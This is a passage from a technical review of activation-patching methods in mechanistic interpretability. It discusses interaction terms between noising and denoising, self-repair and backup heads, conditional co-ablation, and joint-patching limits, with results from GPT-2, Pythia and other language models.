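- F, the failing run
- D, the failing run with one component denoised
- N, the working run with the same component noised

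Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which passes only through the component while everything around it keeps its failing-run state:

PIE = D − F

Dividing this by W − F gives the recovery, R. Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = W − N

The difference between the two is the interaction term (INT):

INT = (W − N) − (D − F) = W − D − N + F

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. Applied to one component in each of the toy cases, the definitions give:

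| Case | W | D | N | F | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, one of ten | +4 | −0.5 | +3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | +4 | +4 | +4 | −1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| AND | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | +4 | −1 | +4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. The interaction is positive if the component has a larger effect when the bypass is in its working state, as in the AND case, and negative if the effect is smaller, as in the OR case. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, so an interaction is always possible. A component with zero interaction can still have a role in the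 behaviour, as the last row of the table shows.

The full gap between the runs also splits into parts:

W − F = PIE + PDE + INT

The pure direct effect (PDE) is N − F, the part of the gap that the bypass closes while the component keeps its failing-run value. In the OR case, the sum is 5 + 5 − 5, because A and B can each close the whole gap and the interaction corrects for counting it twice. In the AND case, the sum is 0 + 0 + 5, because neither the component nor its bypass closes any of the gap alone, so the whole effect is interaction.

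The names can cause confusion because *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) originally defined the "natural indirect effect" as the denoising quantity. In the drug and aspirin example, the researcher withholds the drug but gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. This matches denoising, in which the input stays at its failing value and only the intermediate step changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that reserves "natural" for the noising quantity, so comparing results across papers requires checking which run provided the background. Pearl also showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not necessarily in other systems.

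### When the interaction vanishes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far its bypass moves, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Let δM and δB be the two movements, and let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final metric. Then

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

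and

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which describes how the slope of Ψ in one direction changes with movement in another. The values of the residual stream in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram. H̄ is the average of ∇²Ψ over that parallelogram, and the maximum is the largest curvature anywhere on it.

The formula follows from comparing two sides of the parallelogram. Denoising moves the component from its failing to its working value while the bypass is in its failing state. The noising score measures the effect of the same movement while the bypass is in its working state. The two effects differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope of Ψ along the component's direction, and second derivatives measure that change.

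The toy gates can be written as smooth functions of u and v, the states of A and B, which each range from 0 in the failing run to 1 in the working run. The AND gate is −1 + 5uv, and its second derivative with respect to u and v is +5. The OR gate is −1 + 5(u + v − uv), for which this derivative is −5. Both values match the interactions in the table. The additive case has no uv term, so its interaction is zero.

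The interaction therefore vanishes if the component or its bypass is the same in both runs. It also vanishes if their effects on the metric add up over the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is affine there. In either case, noising and denoising give the same score. The inequality gives an upper limit, so distant prompts and a curved function allow a large interaction but don't guarantee one. Measuring the interaction is easier than calculating the limit, since a researcher who has already run a sweep in one direction needs only one more patched run per component.

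There is some evidence that distance matters as the bound suggests. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their working to their failing values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound also helps explain why Vig and colleagues found, in early work, that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 approximately added up to the total effect on Winobias, a set of sentences for testing gender bias. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, which kept both movements small.

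Artificial test models can make the problem look rarer than it is. Tracr is a tool that compiles a program into a transformer. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these transformers because the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it uses, so the effects of components are mostly additive. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input. Success on these models is weak evidence that a method will rank components correctly in a trained language model.

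### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several families of language models and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a year later than 1517.

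| Task | Difference between the prompts | GPT-2 small | Lowest value in a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 | – |
| Indirect objects (IOI) | The two names swap roles | 0.919 | – |
| Gender bias | A small change affecting gender | 0.603 | – |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
| Indirect objects (IOI) | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

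At the bottom of this range, the direction of patching largely determines which heads appear important. The two IOI rows show that the choice of contrast can matter as much as the task.

The heads in the IOI circuit show where the rankings diverge. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of these heads, partly by ablating whole groups, so their labels provide an independent check. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each failing prompt, and ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small from the most helpful to the most harmful. These are some of the results:

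| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
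| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising underrates the heads that write the answer. Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper's notation) has the largest denoising effect in the model, 2.575, but an interaction of 2.281 cancels most of it, leaving a noising effect of 0.294. The result for head 9.6 is more misleading, because noising it raises the logit difference. In a noising sweep, one of the three name movers would therefore appear harmful. Ranking by absolute size would put it ninth, but with the wrong sign for its role. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Such low scores may arise partly because other heads compensate when a name mover loses its signal.

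Denoising understates the importance of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. All nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank among the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. The failing prompts contain no repeated name, so these heads have nothing to detect. The model also needs both their signals and the right names, as in an AND gate, and restoring one signal does not put "Mary" back into the prompt for the name movers to copy.

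Close agreement between the noising and denoising rankings shows that the interaction hardly affects the ranking for the prompts used, but not that the sweep has found every component involved. Swapping the two names brings the rankings close together, yet noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when the names are unrelated.

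### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against using only denoising, even though it excludes the interaction that distorts noising scores, because ranking heads by denoising would discard most of those that detect the repeated name. They recommend measuring the interaction and reporting it as a separate result. Accounting for every possible interaction would require testing combinations of components, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

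They take this view from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that researchers often treat the mediated interaction term as a nuisance when it may describe a real biological process. Their example of an interaction is acid reflux, which can damage the oesophagus and so lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it causes disease only while the reflux continues. Their example of a pure indirect effect is radiation damage to the reproductive organs, which can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. Treatment that removes the original cause helps in the first case but comes too late in the second.

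For a failing model, a large positive interaction suggests that restoring the component will achieve little unless the researcher also restores something else. A large negative interaction suggests that restoring the component could help in the failing run, but that the working run depends on it much less. If the interaction is close to zero and the component has a clear effect, that effect is about the same in both runs. If all three values are close to zero, the component may be irrelevant, or it may belong to a combination that neither sweep can detect.

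The sign of an interaction does not show which other components are involved, or how. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but induction heads help the model find the right name and negative name movers work against it. Effects can also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect, so a head with a small average may still matter a great deal on some prompts.

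The diagnostic is also hardest to interpret when a computation is diffuse. In the IOI circuit, where the heads' roles were already known, heads with the same role tend to have interactions of similar sign and size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that when many components share a function, each interaction mixes several relationships and may have no clear meaning. Many distributed failures are likely to involve functions shared in this way. The IOI measurements come from a task that GPT-2 small normally performs correctly, so the interactions behind a real error could be larger or smaller.

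## Components that compensate when others are removed

A component can also score low because removing it changes how later components behave. In self-repair, a later head begins to supply what the ablated head supplied, so the output hardly changes and the ablated head looks unimportant. The later head can look unimportant too, since it does little while the first one works. The OR gates in the previous section hide components for a related reason, but both of their inputs carry the signal even before ablation. In self-repair, the later head changes its output after the ablation, so measurements of the intact model may show little sign that it can compensate.

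Some self-repair is a side effect of ordinary arithmetic in the network. Despite the name, the evidence doesn't require a system that detects damage and responds to it.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking their IOI circuit for heads they had missed. Ablating the three name movers barely affected the output, so they repeated path patching on the ablated model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects as backups. They suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours redundant components.

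In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played, and measured the importance of each attention layer and MLP block in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and all later layers recompute.

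One would expect ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect predicts, because it also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers it did less. To see why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every later layer's direct effect after each ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ over later layers (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

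In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers stayed almost the same. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

The two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after early ablations, and MLP blocks contributed more after later ones. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in compensation, and almost all of that compensation came from MLP blocks.

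Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that still work without it, but they did not test this. Their experiments ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, so they did not establish whether single heads behave the same way on ordinary text.

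### Where the repair comes from

They do, according to Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, who ablated individual heads in several model families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the text on which its developers had trained it. Their measure compares the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

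Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed positive self-repair, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows that could compensate.

What remains after the last layer is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything the other components wrote counts for more. If S is the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for a head with nothing else downstream

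Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Even a small change in scale can by itself make up for more than half of a lost direct effect. If the correct logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

LayerNorm rescaling compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. How often the scale factor shrank depended on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the factor shrank in 91% of cases with replacements from other text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct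 logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the LayerNorm scale fixed as an alternative.

A second mechanism explains the MLP behaviour that McGrath and colleagues saw. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron compensates for the other 0.7 because it has nothing left to cancel. Rushing and Nanda called this anti-erasure and traced much of it to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than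 16% of tokens.

Self-repair is also very noisy. The model can compensate almost fully for an ablated head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it does better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, including one with a substantial direct effect, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the damage from ablation. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation scores by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

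Some researchers are not very worried that compensation by other components will hinder the search for circuits, because importance varies so much between components that the most important ones usually remain visible even after partial compensation. That argument suits behaviours with a few dominant heads. It is less reassuring for a distributed failure, where many components may lie close to the cut-off for importance and uneven compensation can determine which of them the analyst keeps.

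### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup becomes active only when other heads are missing, an obvious way to find it is to remove those heads and measure again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a systematic procedure, and first proved that measurements of the intact model can be insufficient. Their proof uses a toy model with a set of primary heads, a backup and an irrelevant head:

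logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is the contribution that produces the right answer. The variable q is 1 while the primary heads are in place and 0 when they are removed. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 but is 0 under ablation. The irrelevant head also has an activation of 1, but it does not appear in the formula.

When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any value of b, so ablating either the backup or the irrelevant head has no effect. Both heads also have zero gradient and equal activations, so any score based on ablation effect, gradient and activation is the same for both. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes w entirely, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

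The proof shows that such a pair can exist, but it doesn't establish that real backups are perfectly dormant. Another important limitation is that it covers only scores that assess each head separately.

The procedure needs a primary set, which for IOI is the three name movers:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each of the other heads alone and record how the logits change.
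3. Ablate the whole primary set together and save the resulting logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn and record the change from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of each head's change in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change v is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

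E(v) = mean of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

This measure gives more weight to likely tokens, ignores any shift that raises all logits equally, and does not require the analyst to know the right answer. A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. The difference between the two logit changes combines every interaction between the head and the primary set, so the analyst need not test each subset. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

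### How well it finds the backups

On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. Zeroing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and zeroing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 total from zeroing each one separately.

They then tested how well different rankings separate the eight backups from the other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

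| Ranking | Name movers during measurement | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based attribution score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Removed | 0.758 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |

Measuring each head's effect only in the damaged model helps, but it also ranks highly the heads that already mattered in the intact model. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes them from the top of the ranking. Despite the figure of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

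The correlation score in the table complicates the case for ablation because it does nearly as well without removing anything. It selects heads whose outputs are large on the same prompts as those of the name movers. The proof does not cover it because it compares heads with one another instead of scoring each separately. In a later test, Gong and colleagues removed each selection of heads along with the name movers and compared the outputs with those after removing the documented backups. The eight heads selected by the correlation score were a poorer match for the backups in this test.

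To check whether the result depends on removing the right heads, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40 on average. So the method does more than detect heads that react to any disturbance of a given size.

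They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values in the intact model so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups instead and 0.27 when they fixed random heads, although the result for random heads varied widely.

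Wang and colleagues had proposed that a complete circuit should respond to damage as the full model does. In a last test on IOI, Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness as the gap between the loss caused by removing the name movers from the full model and the loss caused by removing them from the circuit. A circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model instead reduced it to 0.18, though only one of those was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an analyst has found the right components.

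The evidence is weaker outside IOI. Across twelve combinations of prompt format and primary set in GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads beat random heads in all eight and the next-strongest heads of the same type as the primary set in five. A gradient-based score did about as well on average.

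The main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. The set need not be complete, since a single name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrong members do more harm than missing ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. For an unexplained failure, the analyst may not know even one member with confidence. If self-repair has hidden the primary heads from the first sweep, the analyst has no primary set to supply.

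### Do the backups change when the name movers go?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each backup head matters before and after ablating the name movers, and their results don't fit the usual account well. They ablated heads by replacing their activations with those from matched prompts containing three unrelated names. A positive effect in the table means the head helps the model choose the right name.

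| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
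| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and copies it | −0.36 | +0.24 |

The effects of three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change. The effect of head 11.2, which harms the task in the intact model, increases the most. The interaction term from the previous section does not identify the heads that respond either. It is clearly negative for head 10.10, as expected for a redundant head, but that head's effect is about the same in both conditions. Head 10.2 has an interaction close to zero, but its effect grows sixfold.

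The type of ablation is a likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with unrelated names and Gong and colleagues used zeros by default. Two checks suggest that it is not the whole explanation. When Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with averages and with randomly drawn activations, the ROC-AUC was 0.974 and 0.961 respectively, slightly higher than with zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared averages with matched prompts on the Greater-Than task, where one early MLP block partly compensates for two others. With averages, ablating blocks 1 and 2 together reduced performance by 0.22 more than the sum of their separate effects. With matched prompts, the difference was 0.19.

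Both checks are indirect. The first used random activations from arbitrary positions in other IOI prompts rather than matched ones, and a ranking of all eight backups can score well even if several of them never change. The second concerns MLP blocks on a different task.

Differences in what the studies measured probably explain more. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effect after the ablation, so a head could be chosen even if its effect hadn't changed. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 were already contributing before the ablation. A head's direct contribution can also grow while its total effect stays the same, if later components offset the increase.

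The averages in the two 2026 papers are compatible. Using zero ablation, Gong and colleagues found that the mean effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after the name movers were ablated. The mean increase in the table above is 0.13, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four-fifths of it. Neither paper reports the total effect of every backup using the other paper's type of ablation, so the replacement value could still explain part of the difference. Measuring the direct and total effects of all eight heads with both types of ablation would show whether it does.

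The backups also account for only part of the repair. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference. The combined contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of the increase in the other heads probably comes from the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of −1.25 for head 10.7 in the intact model and +0.27 after the name movers were ablated, a larger change than that of all eight backups combined. An analyst who looked only for heads that copy the right name would miss a head that helps by no longer reducing the logit difference.

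### Layers that correct each other in ordinary runs

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in models with no components removed. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

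In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers' vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and developed during pretraining. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show it.

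Opposite directions alone do not prove that one layer reacts to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's contribution before the second layer received it. The second layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the network. Among the directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, the second layer reversed some almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this idea.

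Completely removing a contribution puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so its response may come from a self-repair mechanism separate from adjacent-layer correction. Evidence from GPT-2 supports this distinction, because researchers discovered backup heads in that model, but it shows no adjacent-layer correction.

The consequences for activation patching described here are inferred, because Patrawala and colleagues did not study the method. If a layer cancels part of what the previous layer writes, patching the earlier layer will also change the correction, and the measured effect will reflect only what remains after the cancellation. The later layer's output from the working run includes a correction to whatever the earlier layer wrote in that run. Inserting that output into the failing run could subtract something that isn't there and leave the real error in place. In either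 case, a fault shared between two neighbouring layers could look weaker than it is or appear to be in the wrong layer.

A researcher could check for this by patching the earlier layer twice, once with the next layer recomputing normally and once with it held at its original output. The difference between the two results would show how much of the patch's effect depends on the next layer's response. The check matters most in the five families that show the correction. Much of the detailed evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, where patching a single layer may give cleaner results than it would in Llama or Gemma.

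## Intervening on several components together

Repairing a distributed failure usually means changing several components at once, and the scores from a single-component sweep may not predict the result. The combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and removing more components sometimes does less damage than removing fewer.

### A failure that takes several patches to repair

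Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied a failure in which the labels of the examples in a prompt override the content of the question. The prompt gives eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then describes a dog. Pythia-1B never ranked "dog" above "cat" on these prompts, but it did so 56% of the time when the examples carried both labels. Liu copied the outputs of attention heads from the mixed-label prompt into the failing one, starting with the head that had the highest recovery on its own and adding others in order:

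| Heads patched together | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | 16.7% |
| Best 2 | 39.1% |
| Best 4 | 87.6% |
| Best 8 | 129.8% |

No head recovers more than 16.7% alone, so the separate recoveries of the best four add up to at most 66.8%. Together they recover 87.6%, at least 20.8 percentage points more than that sum. Some of the difference may be due to the metric. Liu measured the probability of "dog", which started at 0.048, and probability understates small contributions when it is near zero.

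The same pattern was stronger in Llama-3.2-1B. The best single layer recovered 6.7% and the best five together recovered 89.2%, although their separate recoveries add up to at most 33.5%.

### Splitting a group's effect into parts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for what single scores leave out. Let Y(C) be the metric after a researcher noises every component in the set C, so that Y(∅) is the ordinary working run. For two components,

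Y(∅) − Y({A, B}) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The NIE terms are the separate noising effects, and xINT is the cross-interaction, which is whatever remains. For a larger set,

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers every component M in C, and the second covers every subset T with at least two members. Each cross-interaction comes from the runs that noise T and its subsets:

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over all R ⊆ T

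Here |T| is the number of components in T. Three components have four cross-interactions (three pairs and one triple), and ten components have 1,013. The formula always holds because it defines each interaction as the part of the joint effect that smaller sets do not explain. It cannot predict a joint effect from the components' individual scores.

In the earlier OR example, noising either component alone had no effect and noising both lowered the score by 5, so xINT is +5. In the AND example, noising either one or both lowered the score by 5, so xINT is 5 − 10 = −5. A negative xINT means that noising one component has less effect once the other has been noised. Both signs are the opposite of those of the single-component interaction term, which compares two states of the rest of the model.

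Cross-interactions can distinguish heads that the single-component term does not. In the IOI circuit, that term was positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine detecting heads, and all 36 cross-interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This is consistent with heads that work in sequence, where ablating one makes the others less useful. The eight pairs of S-inhibition heads and negative name movers all had positive cross-interactions. Ablating head 8.6 halved the harmful effect of head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

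Such interactions also occur in larger models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable interactions between attention heads and MLP blocks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for three pairs whose members are two or three layers apart.

### When removing everything does less damage

In the clearest example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then the other 118 heads, and then all 144. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for their ranking of single heads.

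| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads together | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 6.19, or about −2.5. Noising every head did less damage than noising only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

This happens because the effect of the 118 other heads reverses when the circuit is noised. While the circuit is intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model choose the right name. Once the circuit is noised, noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Heads that look harmless or helpful in a working run could therefore contribute to an error when something else has gone wrong.

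This matters for faithfulness scores, which researchers compute by ablating everything outside a circuit. Written as a difference, the score is

F = Y(∅) − Y(everything outside the circuit)

This score is the noising effect of the heads outside the circuit as a group, here 1.44, and it includes all the interactions among them. A score near zero can mean that these heads do nothing, or that some help, others harm, and the effects cancel. The score also describes these heads only while the circuit works, so a circuit can score well even if the heads outside it behave very differently when it fails.

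Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, recommend a second measure, kill, which divides the damage from patching the circuit by the damage from patching all candidate components. They express faithfulness as the share of that total damage avoided when only the components outside the circuit are patched. On the figures above, faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 61% and kill is 4.75/3.68 = 129%. Both ratios can exceed 100% because the total damage includes the interaction. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for this circuit is not comparable, because it is a share of the full logit difference and they replaced the heads' outputs with averages.

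### What single patches cannot distinguish

A researcher could patch each component many times, with activations from many prompts, and still be unable to predict the effect of changing two together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains this by looking at the internal states the patches reach.

Suppose component A feeds component B, and a single number describes the output of each, a and b. Their values in the unpatched run are a₀ and b₀. When the researcher patches A, B recomputes. If the connection is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line, b takes the value ma + c. When the researcher patches B, A stays at a₀. Single patches therefore reach only two lines, b = ma + c and a = a₀. The following product is zero everywhere on both:

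g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Adding any multiple of g to a hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b leaves its predictions for single patches unchanged. For example, let a₀ = 0 and let B copy A, so that b = a. One hypothesis is that the output equals a + b, and another is that it equals a + b + a(b − a). If the researcher sets A to 2, B also becomes 2 and both hypotheses predict 4. If the researcher sets only B to 3, A stays at 0 and both predict 3. Setting A to 2 and B to 3 together distinguishes the hypotheses, because the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 7.

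How much remains undetermined depends on which hypotheses the researcher considers. Kadu and colleagues count the cubic ones, which are sums of terms such as a, ab and a²b with a total degree of at most 3. With two components, such a hypothesis has 10 coefficients. Patching one component alone tests the hypothesis along a line, where it reduces to a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The two lines therefore give eight constraints, but one is a duplicate because the lines cross at the unpatched state. Single patches cannot determine the remaining three dimensions, 30% of the total, which are spanned by g, a·g and b·g, where g is the quadratic that equals zero on both lines.

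For k components and degree d, the hypotheses have (d + k)!/(d! k!) dimensions and single patches constrain 1 + kd of them. With cubic hypotheses, this gives:

| Components | Dimensions | Constrained by single patches | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Patching the components jointly, using every combination of four values per component, would determine every cubic hypothesis. This takes 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five.

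The percentages are shares of a space of hypotheses and do not measure how often real networks contain a hidden interaction. They also assume affine connections. For an idealised normalisation step, the simplest term that can be hidden has degree 5. For idealised versions of softmax, the function that produces attention weights, and of the gates in some newer models, no polynomial term can be completely hidden.

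Kadu and colleagues found no exact blindness in 185 runs on trained models, each of which patched the outputs of two attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single patches put some constraint on every cubic hypothesis, because the recomputed states scattered around the line instead of lying exactly on it. But the constraint was often weak in the direction that the theory predicts. In 171 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times as large over the jointly patched states as over the singly patched ones. In 180 runs, this ratio was larger than it was for 95% of randomly chosen directions.

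These figures describe how visible an interaction would be if it existed, but they don't show that it exists. The runs also shared prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after looking at the data.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

To find out whether an interaction actually exists, Kadu and colleagues propose measuring one component's effect twice, before and after changing the other. Let Y(u, v) be the metric when the researcher forces A's output to u and B's output to v, with 0 standing for a component's unpatched output. The four-point contrast is

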